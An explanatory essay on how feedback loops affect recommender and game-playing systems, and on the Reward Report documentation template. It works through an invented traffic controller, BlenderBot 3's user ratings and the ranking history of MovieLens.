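# Documenting what deployed recommender and game-playing systems optimise, and what feedback makes hard to record

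## How a system's output changes the data it learns from

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees out of a catalogue too large to browse. A film website, for example, might show a visitor a page of ten titles, ordered using the ratings visitors have left so far. People mostly rate what they notice, and they notice the top of the first page, so the films there collect ratings quickly while those on page forty collect almost none. When the engineers next fit their model to the ratings, they have plenty of evidence about the films at the top and very little about those on page forty. The new model then orders the films that visitors see next.

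Suppose two films would please visitors equally, but one is on the first page, where 10,000 people see it listed, and the other is on page forty, where 100 do. If 2% of those people leave a rating, the first film gets 200 ratings and the second gets two. If both of the second film's ratings come from people who disliked it, the model predicts a low score and the film stays on page forty, where it may take months to collect the ratings that would correct the mistake. A film that the model overrates goes to the first page, where hundreds of new ratings soon bring the estimate down. The errors that survive retraining are therefore mostly about films that few people were shown.

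De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, distinguish two biases in this kind of data. Exposure bias arises because people can respond only to what they are shown, so a missing rating may mean that a visitor disliked the look of a film or that the film never appeared. Position bias arises because items high in a list draw more attention regardless of merit. Testing does not necessarily reveal either bias, because the ratings that engineers usually hold back to check the model also come from films that earlier models recommended. The same feedback skews both the training data and the test, which *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, treats as a separate problem.

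The extent of this feedback loop in practice is hard to measure because platforms seldom release the data. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated it, starting from real purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. At each step, a simulated person took an item from the recommended list with a fixed probability, the adoption rate, and otherwise chose alone. At the end of each period, the recommender was retrained on all the data so far. When the researchers compared final results across adoption rates, people who followed recommendations more often seemed to consume a wider variety of things. When they held the adoption rate fixed, however, each person's variety shrank over time under every recommender they tried. Overall demand often concentrated on popular items, as it did under most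 recommenders in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which models an online shop.

Measuring only once, at the end, would have suggested the wrong direction. But the simulation is weaker evidence about what caused the narrowing. The adoption rate mainly changed the starting level of variety and had little effect on the decline. When choosing alone, the simulated people drew 40% of their options from the things they had already consumed most, so some of the decline may come from this assumed habit.

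Programs that play board games have a similar feedback loop. Many train by playing against versions of themselves, which is called self-play, so they learn about the positions that their own style of play reaches and little about the rest. For both recommender and game-playing systems, a description that was accurate at launch can become wrong even if nobody changes the code.

### Reward, policy and horizon

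Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which software learns by acting and receiving a score for the result. Its vocabulary is useful here because it has separate words for things that people lump together as "the algorithm". *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on policy for reinforcement learning systems, introduces this vocabulary with an imaginary video app. The app plays a video as soon as the user opens it, and the user either watches to the end or swipes to the next one.

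The choice of the next video is the *action*. The *state* is the information about the present situation that is enough to predict what comes next. The app has to use the user's history of watched and skipped videos as a substitute. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action the system receives a number, the *reward*, which might be the minutes watched. The *objective* is the quantity that the designers have the system maximise or minimise, as the code computes it. In reinforcement learning, this is usually the sum of the rewards over time. Minutes watched are also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what the designers want, which is presumably that people enjoy the videos.

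How far ahead the system counts the consequences of an action is its *planning horizon*. In a companion paper, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022, revised 2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the last step that counts. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards weigh less. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that the app looks three videos ahead. A sensational clip holds the viewer for 10 minutes, after which the viewer tires and watches 2 minutes of each of the next two videos. A documentary holds the viewer for 6 minutes and leaves enough goodwill for 6 and 6 more.

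Clip: 10 + (0.9 × 2) + (0.81 × 2) = 13.42

Documentary: 6 + (0.9 × 6) + (0.81 × 6) = 16.26

The documentary scores higher. If the horizon shrinks to one step, only the first term remains and the clip scores higher, 10 to 6. The clip also scores higher over the full horizon if the discount factor falls below about 0.62. If a record gives the reward as "minutes watched" but omits the horizon and discount factor, readers can't tell which video the app will play.

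A planning horizon can be too long as well as too short. Gilbert and colleagues describe a driverless car that brakes hard just before each stop sign when its horizon is too short. When the horizon is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit, either to save fuel or to prepare for congested junctions miles ahead. In a recommender, a long horizon also carries the risk that the policy with the highest total reward is one that changes what the viewer likes. A system that plans only one step ahead cannot find such a policy by planning.

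### Training once, retraining, and reinforcement learning

On the simplest film site, engineers train a model once to predict ratings, using a fixed set of past ratings. This is supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. The model's recommendations may still influence people, but engineers never train the model on their responses.

Most sites go further and practise *repeated retraining*, in which they fit the model again and again on data gathered while earlier versions were in use. The case study in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the simplest form of this loop, where each round of responses is added to the dataset before the recommender trains again. A full reinforcement-learning system instead adjusts its policy towards higher reward, whereas the retrained model is fitted only to predict better. It may also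 take an uncertain action to learn what happens. De Pasquale and colleagues judge that such recommenders remain largely experimental. The 2022 white paper lists some of the obstacles: millions of possible actions, human behaviour that depends on things no app measures, and models so large that companies could retrain them once a day at most.

The retrained site can still be analysed as a reinforcement-learning system, partly because supervised learning is formally a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward is accuracy and the horizon is one step. Once retraining begins, the same terms also apply at a second level, where the engineers' choice of a new model is an action with consequences. The right-hand column below follows the mapping that Gilbert and colleagues give in their appendix.

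| Term | The site choosing a page for one visitor | The engineers retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The visitor's ratings so far | The population that produces the data |
| Action | A page of ten films | A new set of model parameters |
| Policy | The ranking rule | The rule for refitting the model |
| Reward | The visitor's rating, or minutes watched | Accuracy on the data that arrive afterwards |

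They illustrate the second level with thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise a video. At first, a celebrity's face in the thumbnail predicts clicks well. A recommender that relies on this promotes such videos, so the makers of poor videos add celebrities to their thumbnails, and the face becomes a weak predictor. The new parameters have changed the population that the next model must describe. There is a separate mathematical literature on whether repeated refitting ever settles down under such conditions.

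The analogy has limited predictive power because the retrained site has no long-term strategy. Nothing in its code plans over successive retrainings, and nobody wrote down "accuracy on future data" as a long-term goal. But the analogy does expose a risk that is easy to miss when thinking only in terms of supervised learning. If accuracy is the reward, making people's behaviour easier to predict counts as a success, and a film site can do that by narrowing what its visitors watch.

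### Control, behaviour and exogenous feedback

Gilbert and co-authors divide feedback into three kinds according to what changes. In *control feedback*, the system's actions respond to what it observes while its policy stays fixed. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a thermostat that switches on the furnace when the room is cold. On the film site, a visitor rates three westerns highly and the next page holds more westerns, although the model's parameters have not changed. Similarly, a Go program responds to its opponent's last move during a match with its neural network frozen.

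*Behaviour feedback* changes the policy itself, in response to data or reward that earlier policies produced. A smart thermostat might start heating more aggressively in winter based on its past temperature records. The film site's engineers refit the model overnight on the day's ratings, which changes the order of films the next morning for everyone, including visitors who rated nothing. The Go program's behaviour feedback is self-play training, in which the network's parameters change according to who won and the changed network plays the next batch of games.

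With *exogenous feedback*, the world outside the system's specification changes in response to the system. When a news recommender optimises clicks, editors may start to write headlines that attract clicks, which changes the supply of articles that the designers had treated as given. The game example is AlphaGo, the Go program of the AI company DeepMind. Gilbert and colleagues record that Fan Hui, a professional who played AlphaGo in October 2015, credited training against it with raising his world ranking from about 600 to about 300 in three months. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and its reward had no term for the strength of human players.

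The line between the third kind and the other two depends on what the designers chose to specify. If they had included headline style in the state and given the system a long enough horizon, it would have learned to predict the editors' reaction as well. Gilbert and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that it is feasible. Conversely, if the designers ignore the effects of the system's own actions, all of those effects become exogenous feedback. Classifying a change therefore requires the specification that was in use at the time.

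The logs alone will often not settle the matter. De Pasquale and colleagues model the person using a recommender with two equations, here in simplified notation:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, y_t), \qquad z_t = g(x_t, y_t)$$

The person's internal state $x$, which includes their tastes, depends on its previous value and on the recommended content $y$. The site records only the response $z$, such as a click or a rating, which depends on both $x$ and $y$. If visitors click on more horror films in October, they may have come to like horror, the season may have put them in the mood, or the site may have listed more horror films. An engineer who also knows what the site displayed can begin to separate these explanations.

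Pagan and colleagues instead distinguish five loops by the part of the learning system affected, and *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* adopts their scheme. Their finer division is better for tracing a particular bias. The three-way division is better suited to documentation because each kind of loop needs a different entry: the policy in force, the history of its updates, and observations of the world around it.

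### Model cards and datasheets

Machine-learning teams have two standard forms of documentation. A datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, covers why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and processed it, what uses suit it, and how they distribute and maintain it. A model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, describes a trained model in a page or two, including its version, intended uses, data, and test results for different groups of people. Both are still current advice, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would admit no training dataset to a registry without a datasheet. Both also allow for change. Mitchell and colleagues ask how each version differs from the last, and their sample card compares the fifth version of a classifier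 for toxic comments with the first, which did badly on words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The card shows the improvement, but the team explains how it achieved it in a separate publication. A film site's cards could likewise report rising accuracy for years without showing whether the model had improved or the visitors had become more predictable, because no heading covers what the site displayed between versions. Gilbert and colleagues add that model cards leave out why designers chose a learning method and what evidence would change their minds, and that a model can change behind an interface that looks the same to outsiders. Datasheets have a similar gap, since Gebru and colleagues did not intend them for tracking versions and expected that data which change very frequently, as a recommender's logs do, would need different questions.

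## Reward Reports, a template for documenting what a system optimises

Gilbert and colleagues proposed the Reward Report in a February 2022 white paper for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, as a third document alongside the model card and the datasheet. It describes the optimisation problem: what the system maximises, over what time horizon, and what its designers assume about the world it acts in. The system's owner drafts the report before launch and revises it for as long as the system runs.

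The white paper offered little more than a list of headings. In an April 2022 preprint, the group turned the headings into questions and answered them for the film site MovieLens, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero and an imaginary traffic controller. Gilbert and colleagues presented a short version at a workshop that summer. It opens with Facebook, whose staff changed hundreds of ranking parameters several times a day and could not trace bad effects to particular changes. The March 2023 revision added a report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

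### The six parts of the template

| Part | What the owner writes down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, the dates during which this reward is in use, and a contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the planning horizon, the metrics and the known failures |
| Institutional interface | Whose work the system takes over, whom else it affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
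| Implementation | The reward formula, the states and actions, the measurements, the algorithm and the data flow |
| Evaluation | The tests before launch, and how well they predict live behaviour |
| System maintenance | The schedule of revisions, the events that force an extra one, and the changelog |

The dates in the first part show when a reward was in use, not when the product was. If a film site switches from ranking by predicted rating to ranking by time spent on the page, the old reward gets an end date and the new one a start date. A researcher who later studies the ratings can then see which reward was in use when visitors gave them.

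Under optimisation intent, the owner states the planning horizon and explains why the system learns from data when a fixed model or a hand-written rule might do. The owner also sorts the system's measurements into two lists. A *performance metric* is part of the reward or helps engineers tune the system. For example, if the site's engineers train ten models to predict ratings and launch the one that brings visitors back most often, return visits are a performance metric even though no formula contains them. An *oversight metric* is one that people monitor but don't optimise, and the owner has to explain why it isn't part of the reward.

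Exogenous feedback is recorded under implementation, where the owner lists which changes in the world the system takes into account and which it leaves out as "drift". The film site's owner might write that the model adjusts to each visitor's latest ratings but treats the catalogue and public taste as fixed. If public taste then moves towards whatever the first page has been showing, a later reader at least knows that the designers had assumed taste would stay the same.

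The data-flow entry covers behaviour feedback. The owner records how the system collects data, how often engineers retrain each component and why they chose that frequency, whether they reweight or discard any data, and whether the sources have changed. The owner also judges whether the data could be a biased sample. But the template has no entry for an exposure log, a record of what the system showed to whom, in which position and with what probability. An owner can therefore fill in every heading and admit that the ratings over-represent the first page without giving anyone the data needed to correct for it.

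In the last part, the owner sets a regular schedule for revising the report and names *update triggers*, events or thresholds that oblige the owner to revise it early. The template's examples are a metric that crosses a safety threshold and a group of stakeholders with the power to demand an audit. Lambert and Gilbert, in *Three seasons of RL* (2023), give the simpler example of ChatGPT starting to run on a new model. The *changelog* is a dated list of changes with the reason for each, and Gilbert and colleagues regard it as the main difference between their template and earlier ones. They also want designers to write down what they expect a planned change to do, so that somebody can check this at the next revision.

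### An invented traffic controller, from v0.1 to v0.6

Only the traffic example has a changelog written to show how officials might use it. Project Flow is a real simulator for studying self-driving cars in traffic, but Gilbert and colleagues made up the example's deployment, meetings and complaints.

In their scenario, the California Department of Transportation (Caltrans) runs a controller at the exit from State Route 24 onto Telegraph Avenue, on the border of Oakland and Berkeley. Merging traffic there sets off stop-and-go waves, in which one driver brakes, the next brakes harder and a jam travels backwards along the road. Self-driving cars that subscribe to the controller receive suggested lanes and accelerations, and by driving smoothly they steady the cars around them. At each step the controller's reward is

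$$r(t) = \|v_{\text{des}}\| - \|v_{\text{des}} - v(t)\| - \alpha \sum_i \max[h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0]$$

Here $v(t)$ is the speed of the traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and $h_i(t)$ is the gap in seconds between subscribed car $i$ and the vehicle in front. Gaps shorter than $h_{\max}$, which is one second, reduce the reward, and the factor $\alpha$ of 0.1 scales that penalty. The constant first term adds reward at every step, so the controller loses future reward if it causes a collision, which ends the simulation.

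Suppose the traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two subscribed cars have gaps of 0.6 and 1.5 seconds. If speed is a single average, the reward is 25 − 5 − (0.1 × 0.4) = 19.96. Speed affects the reward far more than spacing does at these settings. The formula has no term for the kind of vehicle or for the streets beyond the exit.

The horizon is also short. Each training run simulates an hour in steps of 0.2 seconds, which makes 18,000 steps (the published example gives 1,800 by mistake). With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward loses half its weight about every 700 steps, or a little over two minutes. A reward ten minutes away has about 5% of its full weight. Effects beyond the simulated hour, such as a driver's decision to take a different route next week, are not counted.

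The first entry, v0.1, dates from October 2020 and describes a system that had run only in simulation. In v0.2, on 1 January 2021, a trial deployment of the controller begins, and Caltrans agrees with the two cities to meet every six weeks and to retrain the model after each meeting. By v0.3, in mid-February, the average reward on the road is lower than the simulation predicted. The engineers suspect that the simulated human drivers may be unrealistic, or that the simulated road may be too short for the waves to form.

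The v0.1 baseline makes this diagnosis possible because it was recorded before anyone had seen results from the road. The designers had fitted the simulated drivers to traffic data from 2019, which Caltrans engineers judge to be still representative of the site, so the remaining explanation is the length of the road. The designers extend the planning horizon (in this entry, a distance rather than a time) from 500 to 800 metres and retrain the controller, after which the discrepancy seems to disappear.

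In v0.4, on 1 April, Caltrans reports that the controller slows down diesel vehicles near the exit. Accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased, so officials leave the reward unchanged and add the throughput and congestion of diesel vehicles to the oversight metrics. By v0.5, in May, both metrics have fallen significantly. Then residents around Emeryville, west of the exit, begin to complain about noise and fumes from diesel vehicles on their streets, and on 12 June the cities call an emergency meeting, described in v0.6. Caltrans officials review the changelog and conclude that the controller has been pushing diesel vehicles away from the exit.

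They need both spring entries to reach that conclusion. They know from v0.4 that the controller treats diesel vehicles differently, and from v0.5 that diesel vehicles have become scarce at the exit. Without these entries, they would have had little reason to connect complaints in one city with a controller that was meeting its targets in another.

But the officials had known about the slowing for ten weeks. Less congestion normally counts as an improvement, so the May figures may have looked like good news. The report lists many triggers for an update, from collisions to changes of staff at city hall, but residents' complaints are not among them, and the agencies are left to agree on how large a shift in a metric is "significant". Even in v0.6, the response is a task force, and nobody has yet changed the controller. The data-flow entry still mentions no known sampling bias, although diesel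 vehicles have been disappearing from the traffic data the site can supply for retraining.

The report also contains record-keeping errors. One passage dates the first record of the slowing to v0.3, but the changelog dates it to v0.4. The v0.3 entry mentions an update to a section on the computation footprint, but the report has no such section. These are small errors in an illustration, but they occurred even though a handful of people wrote all six entries and had no live system to maintain.

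### What outsiders could find out about BlenderBot 3

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 as a research chatbot that would improve from user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues compiled its Reward Report from Meta's publications and correspondence with the designers.

Users could give each message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a short menu of complaints. Out of every 1,000 messages from the largest version, more than 900 got no response. Users reacted positively to about 40, flagged 11 or 12 as off-topic and flagged 11 as nonsensical. Other complaints were rarer.

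People may click only when a message is unusually good or bad, so the chatbot could be much worse than the clicks suggest. The roughly 22 complaints per 1,000 messages could equally come from a chatbot that fails 2% of the time with users who always complain, or one that fails 22% of the time with users who complain about one failure in ten. When Meta's researchers paid people to chat with the bot and judge its replies as they went, these testers rated about 65% of the largest version's replies as good. The two groups had different conversations, but most of the gap between 65% and 4% must come from users who did not click.

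Paid workers reviewed some messages for Meta that users had already rated, and agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. This is fair evidence that the ratings are meaningful, but it doesn't cover messages nobody rated. That gap matters because Meta planned to train later versions on this feedback, after filtering out hostile users. A reply that is relevant and polite but off-putting fits none of the specific complaints on the menu, so retraining would have little information to correct it.

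The report leaves most questions about retraining unanswered. Meta said it would retrain the model but did not disclose how often, on what criteria, or with what data. The authors also could not find out how Meta would weigh users' clicks against the labels it had paid for, or how it would update the filter once hostile users learned to evade it. As of January 2023, the team had not specified any event that would force a retraining or a revised report.

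Even the chatbot's objective is unclear. One entry gives the reward as minimising safety risk, while another lists keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback and some mixture of the two, with priorities that might change after launch. The entries on measurement and engineering tricks are blank. The changelog records no update to the chatbot, so the part of the template that Reward Reports treats as most important went untested on the only company-run system it examined in public use.

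### Uptake and extensions

No company appears to have published a Reward Report on its own product by late 2026. The template's authors wrote all four worked examples, and they ran none of the systems. They sought other contributors through a public repository and a June 2022 workshop, announced as *Building Accountable and Transparent RL* (2022), where they invited researchers to try out and criticise the template on real or imagined systems. Hugging Face's *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a unit Lambert wrote for an online course, also covers the template. *AI Cards* (2024), a proposal for documentation under the European Union's AI Act, lists datasheets, model cards and FactSheets as examples of widely adopted formats, but not Reward Reports.

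Lambert and Gilbert attribute the slow adoption to confusion about what reinforcement learning is. Some engineers see it as a tool for tuning a model, and others as a way of thinking about any system that learns from its own effects. This explanation is plausible, because an engineer who thinks of a recommender as ordinary supervised learning has no obvious reason to write a Reward Report for it.

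Parts of the idea have appeared elsewhere, especially for chatbots that companies train with human feedback. In that method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) argues for releasing more information about reward models publicly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists details for companies to disclose, including how they selected the examples that people judged and how they checked the quality of the judgements. Both proposals overlap with the template's questions about reward and data flow.

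The most developed criticism comes from people who worked on the template. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, object that a Reward Report cannot track performance on key metrics over time, because it changes only when someone revises it. They propose connecting it to an interface that continuously gathers users' comments and sorts them by standard measures, similar to the seven that the HELM benchmark uses for language models, which include accuracy and toxicity.

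The precedent for Reward Reports is the American environmental impact statement, for which agencies had to answer every public comment. A 1977 statement on an oil storage site in Texas dealt with its comments in fifteen pages, while a 2020 statement reported about 59,000 comments. At that scale, some automatic sorting is unavoidable. But fixed categories count only foreseen complaints, and a complaint about diesel vehicles in the next town would probably have been filed under "other". The BlenderBot figures are another reason for caution, since user feedback can remain unrepresentative even when it is collected continuously.

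### Cost, secrecy and self-assessment

Reward Reports are voluntary, but Gilbert and colleagues want them to become mandatory for safety-critical systems. In their white paper, they recommend that outside bodies use the reports to monitor these systems, and their long-term goal is a certificate that would be required for deployment. They expect readers to include regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission. However, a disclosure can be mandatory and still be uninformative. Mehta and colleagues describe a Canadian government questionnaire made up largely of yes-or-no questions with no room to elaborate. They also cite two scholars who read part of a compulsory Chinese filing on the "hot search" list of the social network Weibo and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it.

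The objection that Reward Reports take too much work is harder to answer. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting AI test results, notes that people have to fill in most existing cards by hand, repeating work already done for other documents, and that this burden holds back adoption. A Reward Report also has to be revised repeatedly. The invented controller needs three agencies to meet every six weeks about one motorway exit, and a site that changes its ranking three times a day would make over a thousand changelog entries a year. The closest the proposal comes to a reply is that the frequency of revision should depend on the risks of the domain. That would reduce the work for a small film site, but it does little for a large social network, where changes are frequent and the stakes are high.

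Companies may also object that a full account of the reward would give away trade secrets. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* partly answers this objection by arguing that descriptions of safety measures often reveal nothing a rival could copy, and that companies can show the rest to auditors in private.

Legal exposure may be a stronger deterrent. Gilbert and colleagues want Reward Reports to work as "design receipts" that people harmed by a system could use in court, for instance to show that its designers had foreseen the damage. A lawyer might therefore advise the system's owner to write less. Gilbert and colleagues also see an advantage for careful owners, who could use the same record to show that they had weighed the alternatives and were not negligent. The record helps these owners most where courts or regulators expect one and treat its absence as suspicious, so the advantage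 depends on a requirement that does not yet exist.

The owner of the system chooses the metrics, sets the thresholds and decides what deserves an entry. The white paper would let academics, standards bodies and campaign groups contribute. Hugging Face goes further and places the burden of documentation on the public, because the companies are largely unregulated. Outsiders have less reason to flatter a system, but they know less about it. The BlenderBot report could not establish when Meta would retrain the model, even though the designers answered questions for it.

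## MovieLens and its Reward Report

MovieLens is a non-commercial website that recommends films to people based on how they rated other films. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, opened it in August 1997 after the computer company DEC closed a similar site called EachMovie. GroupLens trained its first recommender on EachMovie's 2.8 million ratings and has also used the site for experiments. By 2015, MovieLens had about 250,000 users and 30,000 films, and 20 to 30 people were joining each day.

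MovieLens is a small site, but many researchers use its ratings to test their recommenders. GroupLens periodically publishes the ratings in anonymised sets, and *MovieLens Datasets* reports more than 140,000 downloads of them in 2014. Anything the site does to its ratings therefore affects a lot of other research.

Gilbert and colleagues compiled the site's Reward Report from a history that two GroupLens researchers, Max Harper and Joseph Konstan, published in 2015. The changelog runs from v0.0 to v4.1, but Gilbert and colleagues wrote every entry years after the event, so it can't supply the predictions that the template asks designers to make before each change. The report also gives the date the site opened, August 1997, when it should give the date of the reward it describes, November 2014.

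### How the site orders its films

When a visitor asks for recommendations, MovieLens first applies any search terms, such as a year or a genre. A recommender then predicts how many stars, from half a star to five, the visitor would give each remaining film. In the version that GroupLens launched in November 2014, the site lists the films in order of this score:

$$0.9 \cdot \text{rank}(\hat{r}_{ui}) + 0.1 \cdot \text{rank}(p_i)$$

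Here $\hat{r}_{ui}$ is the predicted rating of film $i$ by user $u$, and $p_i$ is the film's popularity, measured as the number of ratings it has received from all users in the past 10 days. The rank function replaces each quantity with the film's relative position in the catalogue, from 1 for the largest value to 0 for the smallest, so that the formula can add stars and counts on the same scale. A one-star rating raises $p_i$ as much as a five-star rating does.

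Suppose film A has a rank of 0.90 for predicted rating and 0.20 for popularity, while film B has 0.86 and 0.60.

Film A: (0.9 × 0.90) + (0.1 × 0.20) = 0.830

Film B: (0.9 × 0.86) + (0.1 × 0.60) = 0.834

The site lists film B first, although the visitor would probably like film A more. People who see B near the top may then rate it. If their ratings lift B's popularity rank to 0.80, its score rises to 0.854, while A stays at 0.830. B then moves ahead of every film that scored between 0.834 and 0.854. This is control feedback, because nobody has edited the formula or retrained the recommender.

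A complete changelog of the code could therefore contain no record of the new order. To reconstruct the list a visitor saw on a given day, a researcher would also need that day's popularity counts. GroupLens could recompute them because it stores the time of every rating. To do the same, an outsider would need a complete copy of the ratings and the length of the popularity window.

The documents give different lengths for that window. *Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms*, by Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, describes an experiment that began on the site with the November 2014 launch, and Gilbert and colleagues cite it for the details of the recommenders. It contains the same formula with the same weights, but the popularity term counts ratings from the past 365 days instead of 10. Ekstrand and two of the three co-authors had built or studied recommenders with GroupLens for years,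 so 365 is more likely to be right, unless GroupLens changed the window and neither document mentions it.

The length of the window affects feedback. If a television broadcast brings a film 50 ratings in one week, a 10-day window drops the last of them within about a fortnight, while a 365-day window keeps them for a year. With the longer window, the film would probably jump less at first, because 50 ratings add proportionally less to a year's total than to a ten-day total, but it would have far longer to attract further ratings from its higher position. Gilbert and colleagues give the page length as 10 films and Ekstrand and colleagues give it as 24, which changes how many films get the advantage of appearing on the first page.

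Popularity has a weight of only 0.1, so it makes little difference over the whole catalogue, where a film needs nine points of popularity rank to make up for one point of predicted rank. But a visitor sees only the top of the list, and recent popularity strongly affects which of the few hundred films with the highest predicted ratings reach the first page. In a catalogue of 30,000 films with evenly spaced ranks, the film with the highest predicted rating has a rank of 1.00, and a film 300 places below it has a rank of 0.99. If their popularity ranks are 0.50 and 0.60, their scores are 0.950 and 0.951, so the second film is listed above the first.

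Both documents attribute the popularity term to evidence that it made users more satisfied, but neither cites the evidence.

### What a rating meant at different times

GroupLens repeatedly changed how people rate films and which films they see. These are the changelog entries that matter most for anyone reading the data:

| Version | Changes |
|---|---|
| v1.1, November 1999 | Press coverage brings in many new users; GroupLens switches to a recommender from the company Net Perceptions |
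| v3.0, February 2003 | Half-star ratings; a different type of recommender; newcomers must rate 15 films before they get recommendations |
| v3.2, September 2008 | Users can add films to the catalogue |
| v4.0, November 2014 | Clickable stars that also display the predicted rating; a choice of recommenders; no minimum number of ratings |

MovieLens added half-star ratings in February 2003, after users requested them more than any other feature in a survey. Before then, someone who thought a film was worth three and a half stars had to enter three or four. A four from 2002 may therefore mean something slightly different from a four from 2004, but a model trained on both years treats them as equal.

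The sign-up rules affected which films newcomers rated first. Early versions of MovieLens required newcomers to rate five films and showed them ten per page, nine drawn at random from the catalogue and one from a list of recognisable titles. From 2003, the site chose films for their popularity, leaving out the very best known. The early sign-up ratings are valuable because popularity had little effect on which films appeared, while later ones are skewed towards films that already had many ratings.

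The 2003 rule that newcomers rate 15 films also affected who stayed. The new recommender looked for films that people tended to rate alike, rather than for people with similar ratings as the old one had, and it needed more information about each newcomer. Entering the 15 ratings took 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% of newcomers never finished. At 20 to 30 sign-ups a day, that is roughly 900 to 1,400 people a year. In 2014 GroupLens replaced the requirement with a quicker exercise in which newcomers say which groups of films they prefer. The site then builds a temporary profile from the ratings of existing users with similar preferences.

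In the same release, GroupLens began showing the predicted rating on the same stars that visitors click to enter their own. Someone undecided between three and a half and four stars may choose whichever rating is already shown. If so, the prediction influences the rating later used to check it, and the recommender looks more accurate than it is. Gilbert and colleagues list this kind of anchoring as a possible bias. The only evidence they offer against it is that broad trends in the ratings did not change in 2014, when GroupLens removed a legend explaining what each number of stars meant.

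GroupLens similarly observes that the distribution of ratings stayed surprisingly consistent over 17 years, through the arrival of half stars, two designs of the rating control and a large turnover of users. This is good evidence that no redesign made people rate much more generously or harshly. It is weaker evidence against anchoring. The predictions come from past ratings, so people who drift towards them would tend to keep the average where it was. A strong pull towards the predictions would probably also narrow the spread of ratings, but 17 years of data from 1997 can include little from after the 2014 redesign. People may also have been rating different films even though the distribution was stable.

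Even a large shift in ratings would be hard to attribute to one cause, since GroupLens often changed several things at once. Version 3.0 introduced a new rating scale, a new recommender and a new sign-up rule in a single month. In November 1999, the switch to Net Perceptions coincided with many new users arriving through press coverage. Any difference between the ratings from October and December 1999 therefore has at least two possible explanations, and the changelog can't be used to decide between them.

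The changelog's entry for v4.0 omits that version's most important change, the addition of popularity to the ranking. In the section on metrics, Gilbert and colleagues explain that the site had previously ranked films by predicted rating alone. The changelog entry covers the stars, the legend, the sign-up exercise and the source of the film posters. A reader who went straight to the changelog would therefore miss the only change to the ranking objective in the report.

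### When users choose the recommender

Before v4.0, everyone who visited MovieLens on a given day got predictions from the same model. v4.0 let users choose their recommender, so the version number no longer identifies the model that ranked a visitor's films. The Reward Report is also inconsistent about how many models users could choose from, with three in one entry and four in another.

Ekstrand and colleagues describe all four recommenders, which had names from role-playing games so that users would not know how they worked. The Peasant based its predictions on average ratings. The Bard used a newcomer's preferences among groups of films, and the Warrior was the existing recommender that compared films. The Wizard used matrix factorisation, which learned a list of 50 numbers for each user and each film and predicted a high rating when the two lists matched. When existing users returned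 to the redesigned site, GroupLens assigned them at random to the Peasant, the Warrior or the Wizard and let them switch.

Between November 2014 and March 2015, 748 of the 3,005 users in the study switched models at least once. Most of them tried a few options early and then left the setting alone, although one person switched 7,296 times. In the end, 539 of the 748 had a different model from the one they started with, and the Wizard was the most common final choice.

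The choice of model changed much of what people saw. Ekstrand and colleagues generated a first page of 24 films from each of the three assigned models for every user with enough ratings. Together, the three pages would contain 24 different films if the models agreed completely and 72 if they disagreed completely, and the average was 53.8. The Wizard's films were the least popular of the three sets, which may be why people preferred it, but the study couldn't establish the reason.

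A stored rating consists of a user, a film, a number of stars and a time, but not the model that was ranking films for that user. GroupLens logged switches between models separately, so it could in principle match them to the ratings, but someone who has only the ratings cannot.

### Outside causes and the site's own influence

Gilbert and colleagues note that new films can appear, users can come and go, and tastes can shift. They judge that outside causes are more likely than MovieLens itself to explain such changes, but add that the site's data are too coarse to reveal its own influence. Such data would look much the same whether that influence was large or small, so they can't support a judgement that it is small.

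The judgement has to rest on the site's small size, which is a good argument when it comes to public taste. A website with 250,000 accounts is unlikely to change what the world watches, and Gilbert and colleagues reasonably leave film producers out of the report's scope for this reason. The argument is much weaker for the ratings in the database, because every one of them passed through the site's pages. The sign-up rule of 2003 turned away about one newcomer in eight, so MovieLens itself changed its user population. Gilbert and colleagues accept in their entry on data flow that people rate only films that they have watched and that appear on a page, and that the site affects both.

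The Reward Report also defends the one-step planning horizon on the ground that MovieLens does not aim to shift broad patterns of film-watching. That describes the aim fairly, but a recommender can influence what people watch without anyone intending it.

The timestamps make it hard to measure how MovieLens influences what people watch, because they record when someone entered a rating, which may be years after they watched the film. Suppose a new user spends an evening rating 60 films they saw over the two decades before they joined. A month later, they watch a film because the site recommended it and rate it the next day. MovieLens cannot have caused the first 60 viewings, but the database records all 61 ratings in the same form. A researcher can guess that ratings entered in bulk are for films watched long ago, but no field in the data confirms it.

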